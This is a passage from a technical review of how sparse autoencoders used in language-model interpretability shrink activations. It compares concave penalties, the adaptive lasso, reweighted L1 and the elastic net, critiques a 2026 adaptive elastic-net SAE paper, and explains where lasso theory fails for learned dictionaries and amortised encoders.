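| Square root: λ√z | λ/(2√z) | 4.88, 1.80, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Lp: λz^p, p = 0.2 | λp·z^(p−1) | 4.97, 1.94, 0, 0 | 0.89 |
| Ratio: λz/(z + ε), ε = 0.2 | λε/(z + ε)² | 5.00, 1.97, 0, 0 | 0.90 |

All of the slopes approach zero without reaching it, so shrinkage also approaches zero as activations grow. The tanh penalty's slope falls fastest, exponentially in z. The square-root penalty's slope falls slowest, and its shrinkage halves only when the activation quadruples.

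Konda and colleagues found that an SAE with an ordinary ReLU encoder cannot compute these codes exactly, because the negative offset that switches off weak activations also distorts strong ones. A concave penalty removes the incentive to shrink large activations, but the ReLU encoder still cannot combine a sharp cut-off with correct magnitudes, whereas Gated and JumpReLU encoders can.

#### The tanh penalty

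In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* report of February 2024, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues suspected that shrinkage limited how much of a language model's performance their SAEs preserved. They chose the tanh penalty because it pushes barely active latents towards zero as hard as the L1 penalty does, but hardly pushes strongly active ones.

At equal sparsity, SAEs with the tanh penalty preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to many more latents that fire often, some on over 10% of inputs. They varied λ and B over a wide range and made small changes to the autoencoder, but this did not fix the problem, and they set the penalty aside.

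The flat part of the penalty may explain these high-frequency latents. For a latent that is strongly active on many inputs, an L1 penalty grows in proportion to its activation, while a tanh penalty can never exceed λ/B per input. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs likewise do not penalize stronger activations more, and they also had more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs. But the Anthropic team found evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, under which a strong enough tanh penalty should have removed the high-frequency latents, because it did not remove them.

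Anthropic thought a solution to shrinkage might still involve a modified penalty, but was also interested in Wright and Sharkey's method of retraining without a penalty. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, describes Anthropic's later training recipe, which uses techniques from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' 2024 work.

#### The ratio penalty

*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* tested the ratio penalty on GPT-2 small. With orthonormal atoms, the penalty's threshold is √(2λ) − ε/2, so for small ε it is close to an L0 penalty. One SAE trained with the ratio penalty had 13.8 active latents per input, a squared error of 0.00078 and 94 dead latents, compared with 14.6, 0.0011 and 3,777 for a public SAE with an L1 penalty.

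The penalty does not account for all of the improvement. The new SAEs also had an extra loss term that discouraged latents from firing too rarely, and without it many latents died and the squared error was much larger. Their encoder also did not subtract the decoder offset from the input.

Another of these SAEs had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, whereas the L1 SAE had none. These latents seemed reasonably interpretable on a quick inspection, and several responded to a token's position in the text. A tanh penalty in the same experiments worked less well than the ratio penalty but did not produce high-frequency latents. Anthropic's problem may therefore depend on the model, the layer or the training method.

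#### The square-root penalty

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tested a square-root penalty on the third layer of Pythia-70M in *Replacing the L1(feature_activations) penalty function with L1(sqrt(feature_activations))*. Their colleague Lucia Quirke had trained SAEs with this penalty and noticed fewer weak activations with no clear meaning.

At most sparsity levels, the square-root SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better than L1 SAEs with the same number of active latents. The largest improvement was in the length of the reconstructions, as one would expect if the penalty reduced shrinkage, and the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. But at around 15 active latents, the L1 penalty did better. The square-root SAEs also had more latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, which Anthropic had found to be mostly uninterpretable. A fourth-root penalty, whose slope falls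 faster, did worse than the square root.

Riggs and Brinkmann suggested using √(0.1z) to change where the penalty flattens. But √(0.1z) is about 0.32√z, so this would only weaken the penalty, as lowering λ does. Moving that point relative to the threshold takes a second parameter, such as B in the tanh penalty or a in SCAD.

#### Lp penalties with a falling p

Every Lp penalty with p below 1, including the square root, has an infinitely steep slope at zero. An activation of zero is therefore a local minimum however large the raw coefficient, and gradient descent can get stuck there. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) saw training get stuck in local optima when they fixed p at a low value from the start.

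Their solution, p-annealing, adapts a technique from compressed sensing. Training starts with p = 1, the ordinary L1 penalty. After 10,000 steps, p starts to fall linearly, reaching 0.2 at the end of training. Lowering p changes the size of the penalty, so they continually adjust λ to keep the total penalty on recent activations constant. The L1 phase brings the SAE close to a good solution before the concave penalty corrects it.

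They tested the method on two small language models, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The board state provides a list of features that a good SAE should find, such as a knight on a particular square. For each feature, they chose the latent that best predicts it when treated as an on/off signal. Their coverage score is the average accuracy of these predictions across features. This tests interpretability more objectively than asking people to judge latents.

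SAEs with p-annealing consistently scored better than those with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was similar to that of Gated SAEs, which take more compute to train, but the Gated SAEs preserved more of the chess model's performance. The two methods reduced shrinkage by similar amounts, as measured by relative reconstruction bias.

Karvonen and colleagues thus found no loss of interpretability from a concave penalty, unlike Anthropic with tanh. Making the penalty concave gradually may have helped, but the tests also differed in other ways. An SAE can score well on coverage if it has one good latent for each known feature, even if its other latents are hard to interpret. Even the best SAEs had a coverage of only 0.48 for chess pieces and 0.52 for Othello discs, while classifiers trained directly on the models' activations scored 0.98 and 0.99.

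## Adaptive weights: the adaptive lasso and its 2026 use in sparse autoencoders

A concave penalty reduces shrinkage on large coefficients, but it can create local minima. The adaptive lasso avoids them by fitting twice. The first fit roughly estimates every coefficient, and the second is a lasso with a lighter penalty on the coefficients whose first estimates were large.

### Weights from a first estimate

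Zou proposed the method in 2006. Let β̂ⱼ be the first estimate of coefficient j, for example from least squares, and let γ be a positive number (unrelated to the γ of MCP or of reconstruction bias). The second fit minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ wⱼ|zⱼ|, where wⱼ = 1/|β̂ⱼ|^γ.

With orthonormal atoms and the raw coefficients as first estimates, each raw coefficient u becomes

z = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ/|u|^γ, 0).

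The table applies this rule to the running example with λ = 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary lasso.

| γ | Weights for 5, 2, 0.8, 0.3 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45, 0.71, 1.12, 1.83 | 4.55, 1.29, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.33 | 4.8, 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.25, 1.56, 11.1 | 4.96, 1.75, 0, 0 |

For γ = 1, the threshold is √λ and the shrinkage is inversely proportional to the raw coefficient. The adaptive lasso therefore shrinks a coefficient at ten times the threshold by one-tenth as much as a lasso with the same threshold would. At the universal threshold of 3.72, a raw coefficient of 10 becomes 8.6, between SCAD's 7.8 and MCP's 9.4.

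The weights are fixed before the second fit starts, so its penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values and the problem is convex. To solve it with ordinary lasso software, one divides each atom by its weight, runs the lasso, and then divides each resulting coefficient by the same weight.

The earlier argument that a convex penalty must shrink every surviving coefficient by at least the threshold covers a single fit. It does not apply to the adaptive lasso, which uses the data twice. With orthonormal atoms and γ = 1, the two fits together give the same estimates as one concave penalty with slope (√(z² + 4λ) − z)/2. This slope starts at √λ and falls towards zero at a rate of at most ½ per unit of z, so the estimates do not jump.

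### What the first estimate must get right

Breheny argues that the weights don't have to be very precise, which answers the concern that choosing them requires already knowing which coefficients are large. Suppose the first estimates have a standard error of 0.01, and λ is set so that any estimate below 0.032, about three standard errors, becomes zero. A lasso with that threshold would lower a coefficient of 1 by 0.032. The adaptive lasso with γ = 1 lowers it by 0.032², or 0.001, which is a tenth of a standard error. An error of 0.01 in the first estimate barely changes that reduction.

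The same calculation shows how the adaptive lasso achieves the oracle property, which Zou proved. The lasso lacks this property because its shrinkage equals its threshold, which must stay well above the noise. With γ = 1, the adaptive lasso shrinks a fixed coefficient by an amount proportional to the square of the threshold, so this shrinkage can become negligible relative to the noise as the data grow. Leeb and Pötscher's objection still applies, because their result covers every estimator that sets truly zero coefficients to zero with probability approaching one.

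Zou's main theorem requires the error of the first estimate to shrink like 1/√n, as it does for least squares. A remark weakens this to convergence at any rate, provided that λ grows at a matching rate. The first estimates of truly zero coefficients then approach zero, so their weights grow without limit, while the other weights converge to finite values.

When there are more predictors than measurements, analysts often use the lasso for the first fit. Any variable whose coefficient the lasso sets to zero gets an infinite penalty weight, so the second fit excludes it too. Breheny describes the extreme case in which the weight is zero for every variable the lasso selected and infinite for the others. The second fit is then least squares on the selected variables, so refitting is a form of adaptive weighting.

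Adaptive weights can also correct the lasso's selection. In the three-atom example with true coefficients 5, 2 and 0, the lasso at λ = 1 returned 3.57, 0.57 and 0.71, wrongly including the third atom. With these values as first estimates and γ = 1, the weights are 0.28, 1.75 and 1.4. A second fit with λ = 0.2 returns 4.94, 1.65 and 0. The third atom is removed even though its first estimate was larger than the second atom's, because the small weight on the first atom leaves less of the input unexplained.

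### The nonnegative garrote

A method with nearly the same formula as the adaptive lasso is older than the lasso itself. *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (Breiman, 1995) starts from the least squares estimates and multiplies each by its own factor cⱼ. The factors are chosen to minimise the squared error, but none may be negative and their sum may not exceed a bound s. Tightening the bound sets some factors to zero and lowers the rest.

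With orthonormal predictors, the factor is 1 − λ/u², or zero if that is negative. A larger λ corresponds to a tighter bound. In the running example with λ = 1, the factors are 0.96, 0.75, 0 and 0, which give coefficients of 4.8, 1.5, 0 and 0, exactly as in the adaptive lasso with γ = 1. Zou showed that, in general, the two methods differ only in that a garrote coefficient cannot take the opposite sign to its least squares estimate.

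Breiman wanted the garrote to be a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. On 330 daily ozone measurements from Los Angeles with 44 candidate predictors, subset selection kept five variables and had an estimated prediction error of 10.0, while the garrote kept seven and had an estimated error of 9.0.

According to Breiman, a preprint of his article on the garrote prompted Robert Tibshirani to devise the lasso. Tibshirani objected that the garrote depends on the sign and size of the least squares estimates, which can be poor when predictors are highly correlated or the model overfits. The lasso avoids that dependence, but it shrinks large coefficients more than the garrote does. Zou's adaptive lasso uses an initial estimate again, but lets the user choose which one.

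### Reweighted L1

If one round of reweighting helps, the second estimate can supply weights for a third. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, start with equal weights, solve the L1 problem, set

wⱼ = 1/(|zⱼ| + ε),

and repeat. The small positive number ε keeps the weights finite, so a coefficient that is zero in one round can return in the next.

Repeating the reweighting minimises a concave penalty, Σ log(|zⱼ| + ε). The slope of this penalty at the current estimate is the weight, 1/(|zⱼ| + ε), so each round replaces the logarithm with its tangent at that point. A concave curve lies on or below its tangents, so a new estimate that improves the objective with the tangent improves it at least as much with the logarithm. Each round solves a convex problem, but the sequence can end in a local minimum.

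Candès and colleagues mostly worked without noise and required an exact fit. In the penalised form used here, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two nonzero coefficients in the running example start at their lasso values of 4 and 1, move to 4.78 and 1.33, and settle at 4.81 and 1.5. The other two stay at zero. The result depends on the starting point, because if the second coefficient started at zero, its weight would be 2 and it would stay there. Candès and colleagues warn that a smaller ε makes bad local minima more likely, and suggest setting it slightly below the expected size of the nonzero coefficients.

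In tests on signals with 256 entries and 100 random measurements, the ordinary L1 method needed about four measurements per nonzero entry to recover a signal perfectly. Four rounds of reweighting lowered this to about three. The gain was large when the nonzero entries varied in size and very slight when they were all 1 or −1. Reweighting works by identifying the largest entries early, which isn't possible when all the nonzero entries have the same magnitude.

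In their test with noisy data, they still refitted by least squares after each round of reweighting to correct what they call a systematic bias. Reweighting mainly improved selection, cutting the average number of false variables from 3.25 to 0.5 while still finding nearly all eight true ones.

*On the adaptive elastic-net with a diverging number of parameters* (Zou and Zhang, 2009) describes Candès and colleagues' work as a use of the adaptive lasso idea, though they do not cite Zou. The same straight-line approximation works for SCAD. Hesterberg and colleagues report Zou and Li's result that a single round is enough to give SCAD's large-sample efficiency.

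### The elastic net and its double shrinkage

The adaptive lasso inherits the lasso's instability when predictors are highly correlated. If two predictors are nearly identical, a small change in the input can move the whole coefficient from one to the other. Zou and Hastie's elastic net reduces this instability by adding a second penalty, λ₂‖z‖², on the coefficients z. Splitting a coefficient of 4 into 2 and 2 leaves the L1 norm at 4 but halves the sum of squares from 16 to 8, so similar predictors share the coefficient.

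The elastic net's added term also shrinks the coefficients. With orthonormal atoms, the elastic net first subtracts λ and then divides by 1 + 2λ₂. With λ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.125, the raw coefficients 5 and 2 become 4 and 1, and then 3.2 and 0.8. In the slides *ElasticNet*, Zou calls this double shrinkage and removes the second part by multiplying the solution by 1 + 2λ₂, here 1.25, which restores the lasso's values of 4 and 1.

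Zou and Zhang combined the two ideas in the adaptive elastic net. It gets its first estimate from an elastic net, fits again with both adaptive weights and an L2 term, and keeps the final multiplication. In their simulations, SCAD did as well as the adaptive elastic net with 400 measurements and moderate correlation, but it could do much worse when the correlation was high or the sample was small. Their proof of the oracle property assumes fewer predictors than measurements and no near-exact dependence among the predictors. An SAE dictionary with more atoms than dimensions violates both assumptions.

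### The adaptive elastic net SAE

In May 2026 Chaudhry and colleagues brought this method to SAEs as the AEN-SAE. Its encoder is an ordinary ReLU encoder, and its loss, averaged over inputs, is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖².

Fitting every input twice would be too slow, so the weights come from a running average of each latent's activation:

1. After each training step, compute the latent's mean activation over the batch, counting the inputs where it is off as zeros.
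2. Mix this into the running average, giving the new value a share of 0.001 or 0.0001. The average therefore covers roughly the last 1,000 or 10,000 steps.
3. Take the mean of the running averages of the most active latents, usually the top 5%, as a reference.
4. Divide the reference by the latent's own running average and raise the result to the power γ, usually 0.5.
5. Clip the weight to between 0.01 and 10.

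If these weights applied from the start of training, a latent with an unlucky random initialisation would have a low average, get a heavy penalty and never recover. All weights therefore stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps. On Pythia-70M, they then move to their adaptive values over the next 2,000 steps.

The L2 term is meant to keep the code stable. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that when atoms overlap, the exact lasso code changes too abruptly for a one-layer encoder to approximate, and that this causes latents to switch off permanently. They prove that, with fixed weights, the L2 term limits the change in the optimal code to 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in the input. This limit is loose in practice, with a factor of about 35 at λ₂ = 0.0001, the value they used on Llama 3.1 8B.

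### Dead latents and explained variance

Chaudhry and colleagues compared the AEN-SAE with a TopK SAE on artificial data and two language models, Pythia-70M and Llama. Each artificial input was the sum of 16 atoms from a dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions. When the atoms were unrelated, the AEN-SAE had no dead latents and explained slightly less variance than TopK. The first two rows of the table show results from a harder version of the artificial data, in which all atoms shared a strong common direction. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for Pythia-70M and 131,072 for Llama.

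| Data | Active latents, TopK / AEN | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, overlapping | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Artificial, overlapping | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 / 18.2 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 / 33.9 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
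| Pythia-70M | 128 / 127.5 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 34.5 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 / 68.8 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The AEN-SAE had fewer dead latents in every row except the sparsest on Pythia. But its advantage in explained variance on the overlapping artificial data did not carry over to either language model. On Llama it explained less variance with 126 active latents than TopK did with 32. Chaudhry and colleagues call the loss on Pythia modest and describe the AEN-SAE as a different trade-off that favours using the whole dictionary. They have not yet tested whether the additional live latents are interpretable.

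The comparison probably overstates the gain in live latents. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive inactive latents, because they wanted to compare the methods without it. A TopK SAE trained in the usual way, with this loss, would probably have fewer dead latents than the TopK SAEs in the table.

The evidence on duplicate atoms is mixed. Chaudhry and colleagues measured each atom's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour. The 90th percentile of this similarity was lower for the AEN-SAE than for TopK at every sparsity level on Llama, but higher on Pythia (0.63 against 0.33 at about 32 active latents). Chaudhry and colleagues count both results as advantages of the AEN-SAE.

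### Does the shrinkage disappear?

Chaudhry and colleagues claim that adaptive weights eliminate shrinkage, but their own measurements suggest otherwise. On Pythia with about 128 active latents, the L1 norm of the reconstructions divided by that of the inputs was 0.876 for the AEN-SAE and 0.954 for TopK.

A ratio below 1 can also come from incomplete reconstruction. An SAE with no shrinkage that explains 90.4% of the variance should have a ratio of about √0.904, or 0.95, which is what TopK scored. The AEN-SAE explained 85.4%, so incomplete reconstruction alone should give it a ratio of about 0.92. Shrinkage probably explains the remaining gap of about five percentage points. This estimate is rough because the ratio uses L1 norms and explained variance leaves out the average activation.

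On the overlapping artificial data, both kinds of SAE scored at least 0.996. This is weak evidence that their activations were correct, because the SAEs explained only about half to two thirds of the variance. Nearly all of each input's length lies along the direction the atoms share, so an SAE can reproduce that length with the wrong latents.

The supporting theorem is also weaker than the claim. It covers an idealised version with unclipped weights, where the L1 penalty falls to zero for every useful latent and grows to infinity for the rest. The code then converges to the minimiser of ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ₂‖z‖² over the useful latents. This objective still contains the L2 term, and the AEN-SAE has no counterpart to Zou and Zhang's final multiplication.

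A more serious problem is that a latent counts as "useful" here if it is active on at least some inputs, even if it isn't needed on the current one. Suppose all four latents in the running example are useful somewhere in the training text. The penalty then vanishes for all of them, and the limiting code is almost exactly 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3. This removes the L1 shrinkage, but also the selection of latents on each input. The trained SAE therefore needs a penalty on useful latents to keep the code sparse, and that penalty shrinks them.

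The amount of shrinkage the L2 term adds depends on how the code scales the error. In the loss as written, λ₂ = 0.0001 lowers the activation of a latent that fires alone by only 0.02%. If the code averages the squared error over the entries of the input, as SAE code often does, the same setting lowers the activation by about 9% on Pythia and 45% on Llama. That would help explain why a setting carried over from Pythia did so badly on Llama.

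### One weight for every input

Zou's weights belong to one coefficient in one regression, where the first estimate is a guess at the very number that the second fit will estimate. In an SAE a latent's activation differs from one input to the next, but the AEN-SAE gives the latent the same weight on all of them. With orthonormal atoms, its best activation on any input is

z = max(u − λ₁w, 0)/(1 + 2λ₂).

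This is soft thresholding with a separate penalty for each latent. It subtracts the same λ₁w from a latent's strong and weak activations, whereas Zou's rule would subtract less from the strong ones. More training text makes the running average more precise, but the average still does not estimate the latent's activation on a particular input.

The average also combines how strongly a latent fires with how often it fires. Suppose one latent has a raw coefficient of 5 on one input in a thousand, and another has a raw coefficient of 2 on one input in ten. Ignoring shrinkage, their averages are 0.005 and 0.2. If the reference is 0.2 and γ = 0.5, their weights are 6.3 and 1. On an input where both fire, and ignoring the L2 term, λ₁ = 0.5 shrinks 5 and 2 to 1.8 and 1.5. The ordinary lasso would give 4.5 and 1.5, and Zou's weights with the same γ would give 4.8 and 1.6. The shared weights therefore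 shrink the stronger activation more than either alternative does, because its latent fires rarely, as one that responds to a specialised topic would.

The choice of reference also prevents the weights from becoming as small as Chaudhry and colleagues claim. They state that consistently active latents approach the minimum weight of 0.01, which makes their shrinkage negligible. With γ = 0.5, a latent would reach that minimum only if its running average were 10,000 times the reference. The reference is the mean of the top 5% of latents, which number about 6,554 on Llama, so no latent's average can be more than about 6,554 times the reference, and no weight can reach the minimum. Latents outside the top 5% are less active than the reference, so their weights are about 1 or higher.

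The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the method as giving active latents small weights, which agrees with the formula, since a larger running average gives a smaller weight. But when they explain the results on Pythia, they say that highly active latents are "penalized more strongly" and that this stops a few latents from dominating.

According to the formula, the adaptive weights should favour latents that are already active, because a latent that fires less gets a heavier penalty, which makes it fire even less. When Chaudhry and colleagues used adaptive weights without the L2 term, most of the SAEs trained on the overlapping artificial data collapsed to fewer than two active latents per input. This fits the formula, though they attribute the collapse to correlation between atoms. The L2 term is a more likely reason than the adaptive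 weights for the AEN-SAE's low number of dead latents, because it encourages similar latents to share an activation. It cannot be the whole explanation, since SAEs with the L2 term and equal weights had more than 200 active latents per input on Pythia.

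## Where the lasso analogy fails for sparse autoencoders

The lasso's shrinkage formulas describe the exact solution for one input and a fixed dictionary. An SAE learns its dictionary under the same penalty, and its encoder only approximates the solution. Both differences add errors that the formulas don't include, some of which also make activations too small.

### Atoms learned under the penalty

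In regression the penalty can distort only the coefficients. In dictionary learning it can also turn the atoms away from the true feature directions.

With two orthogonal features, an atom exactly along each, and λ = 1, the lasso makes each coefficient 1 too small when both features are active. This leaves one unit of each feature in the residual. Gradient descent moves every active atom towards the residual in proportion to that atom's activation, so each atom tilts towards the other feature. Without shrinkage, the residual would be zero and neither atom would move.

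A trained decoder offset absorbs the average residual. The tilts then cancel if the two features occur independently, but some tilt remains if their occurrences are correlated. Dorrell derives a formula for the optimal atoms in which correlated features mix whenever λ is above zero, with the mixing disappearing as λ approaches zero. Atoms for features that tend to occur together lean towards each other.

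One atom can come to stand for several features, which is a larger distortion than shrinkage, and lowering λ does not prevent it. Suppose two features have raw coefficients of 3 and 4 on the same input. With separate atoms and λ = 1, the activations are 2 and 3 and the loss is 6. A single atom along the features' sum has a raw coefficient of 5, an activation of 4 and a loss of 4.5. If the dictionary has spare atoms, training can therefore lower the loss by using one for the combination. A least squares refit then raises the activation from 4 to 5 and reconstructs the input perfectly, but the code still represents the two features with one latent.

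Dorrell shows that with an unlimited dictionary, the L1 penalty would lead to a separate atom for every direction in the data. Another atom can lower the loss as long as some input has a residual longer than λ. By the lasso's slope condition, the residual has an inner product of λ with every active atom, so its length can equal λ only if it points exactly along each of them. It cannot point along two different atoms, so each input would end up with only one active atom.

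Real dictionaries are narrower, but the same reduction in L1 norm affects nested features. In Dorrell's example, "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. No optimal L1 dictionary has separate atoms for these two features, whatever the value of λ. An optimal dictionary can instead have one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs, which interpretability researchers call feature absorption. If the two features' directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, the code for a labrador has an L1 norm of 1.41 instead of 2.

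Dorrell tested the underlying condition on an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on text like the training data, though some did on French or German Wikipedia and on computer code. We should therefore expect the L1 objective to produce no nested latents, so their absence is poor evidence about how the language model represents hierarchies.

Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, studied an encoder that runs many steps of a lasso solver. They proved that bias in the codes enters the gradient that trains the dictionary's atoms, and they proposed two remedies. One lets λ decay towards zero over the solver's steps, which removes the bias from both the codes and the dictionary. The other keeps λ fixed in the encoder but trains the network on reconstruction error alone, which brings the atoms closer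 to the true ones. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs resemble the second remedy, since their dictionaries also learn only from reconstruction error. The proofs assume that the starting dictionary is already close to the true one, and there is no guarantee of this for a language model.

A refit on fixed atoms cannot turn them back, which is how Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the small gain from correcting magnitudes alone.

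### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best sparse codes a solver could find for the same inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear map followed by a ReLU is not flexible enough when there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together. The core of the argument is short:

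1. If feature 1 is active alone with strength 5, its latent must return 5.
2. If feature 2 becomes active as well, its latent's linear map adds some multiple of feature 2's strength to the first latent's value. The first latent must still return 5, so that multiple has to be zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond to its own feature and ignore all others. This needs at least as many dimensions as features.

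The argument doesn't depend on how the encoder sets latents to zero, so it also applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which leave the values of active latents unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder can shrink activations even without a sparsity penalty. Suppose three unit-length atoms lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a correlation of −0.5, and the encoder uses the atoms themselves as its weights. A feature that is active alone gets the right value. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each of their latents returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. A nonnegative lasso solver with λ close to zero would return values close to 1 for both.

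O'Neill and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. It does not establish how large the errors are on typical inputs. Earlier theorems guarantee that similar encoders usually find the right support when the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary.

To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and scored each method by the correlation between its estimated codes and the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for the codes throughout training, beat the SAE by about 10% on both the codes and the atoms. Training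 an SAE first and solving for the codes afterwards gave about the same score as the SAE alone.

The encoder's errors thus seem to do much of their harm during training, when they cause the SAE to learn worse atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found that SAEs improved when each feature had more dimensions, but their performance levelled off far below that of methods that solve for each code. This happened even where theory guarantees that an L1 solver with the right dictionary recovers the codes exactly.

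O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o write an explanation of a latent and a second copy use that explanation to predict which texts would activate the latent.

| Encoder | Active latents | Normalised squared error | Median interpretability score |
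|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Iterative L1 solver | 18.6 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer was clearly better, but a smaller amortisation gap may not be the reason. The solver should have had the smallest gap, yet its latents were no easier to interpret than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the solver's dictionary poorly, and they have no explanation for why the encoder with a hidden layer did better.

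Later evidence is mixed as well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that solving for the codes made latents on Pythia-160M more selective for particular concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed better than ordinary ones but were worse at predicting known properties of the text from a few latents. In one comparison in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder chose about 82% of the same atoms as orthogonal matching pursuit, and refitting the coefficients lowered the relative error by only 0.024. With an ordinary dense dictionary, the pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

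### Each input has a fixed number of measurements

The oracle property describes how estimates of one set of coefficients behave as measurements accumulate, but more training text adds no measurements to any one code. A wider language model would add measurements to each code, but it would probably represent more features too.

The convergence rates for the lasso and the refit have the same limitation. Suppose there are s = 20 active latents, p = 4,000 atoms, n = 512 dimensions and noise of standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, the lasso's rate of σ√(s log p/n) gives an error of 0.57σ, and least squares on the true support gives 0.20σ. More text would not reduce either error, because it does not change n.

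Training on more text improves the dictionary, because all inputs share it. But the dictionary converges to the one that minimises the penalised loss, even if that dictionary has tilted or combined atoms.

Regression theory also usually assumes that the noise is unrelated to the predictors, but in an SAE the "noise" is whatever the dictionary fails to represent, which may include real features that overlap with its atoms. A larger dictionary may represent some of those features, so there is no fixed σ from which to compute the universal threshold.

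Lasso results that do not rely on large samples still apply to each input if a solver computes the code exactly. These include the formula for the bias on a given support, the proof that the reconstruction is too short, and the irrepresentable condition.

### Correlated atoms and features that occur together

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers guarantees for a fixed number of dimensions. In the version O'Neill and colleagues use, recovering K active features out of N requires more than about K log(N/K) dimensions. For 36 active latents out of 16,896, that is 221, well below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. However, this bound leaves out a constant and assumes that atoms overlap about as little as random directions do, whereas trained atoms overlap more.

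Dictionary learning also depends on which features occur together. A regression theorem can treat the support as fixed, but proving that training finds the right atoms requires assumptions about how the support varies between inputs. Tolooshams and Ba assume that the active features are selected uniformly at random. Nested features such as "dog" and "labrador" violate this assumption.

Some dependence is harmless. If each input contains at most one of a set of categories, and at least half of the inputs contain none of them, then separate atoms for the categories pass Dorrell's test however the atoms are arranged. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, so training may still not find these atoms.

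### Measuring bias without true coefficients

Statisticians can measure the lasso's bias directly by simulating data with known coefficients. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare an SAE's reconstructions with its inputs instead. However, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the SAE has recovered the true features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports an SAE that reconstructed artificial data with four known features almost perfectly, although none of its atoms matched a true feature.

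For example, suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has atoms (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, the first feature alone gives activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the second gives 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The SAE reconstructs both features and every combination of them perfectly, so the relative reconstruction bias, γ, is exactly 1, even though no atom points along either feature. An L1 penalty would penalise this dictionary, because the activations for a feature of strength 1 have an L1 norm of 1.4, compared with 1 for the true atoms. Removing the penalty to avoid shrinkage also removes this pressure towards the true atoms, unless another sparsity constraint replaces it.

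Besides the penalty, misalignment between a feature and its learned atom can also make activations too small. Suppose a feature has strength 5 and the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the feature's direction. The best approximation along the atom has length 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and the rest of the input is at right angles to the atom.

Another is regression dilution, in which noise in a predictor lowers the fitted slope. Suppose a latent's feature has strength 5 on half of the inputs where it is active and 2 on the other half. Overlap with other active features adds noise to the encoder's reading, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Other latents already reconstruct those features, so the ideal activation is the true strength without the noise. If the encoder can only multiply its reading by a constant, the best constant is

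14.5/(14.5 + 4) ≈ 0.78,

where 14.5 is the mean square of the true strengths and 4 that of the noise. The average activations are then 3.9 and 1.6.

Adding an offset lowers the best slope to 2.25/(2.25 + 4) = 0.36, where 2.25 is the variance of the true strengths. The averages become 4.0 for strong activations, which is too low, and 3.0 for weak ones, which is too high. The accidental activations that Wright and Sharkey suspected in rare latents would cause this kind of dilution.

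The table compares the causes for a feature of strength 5. The refit solves for the activations on each input, using the correct support and, except in the second row, the correct atoms.

| Cause | Activation | γ | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
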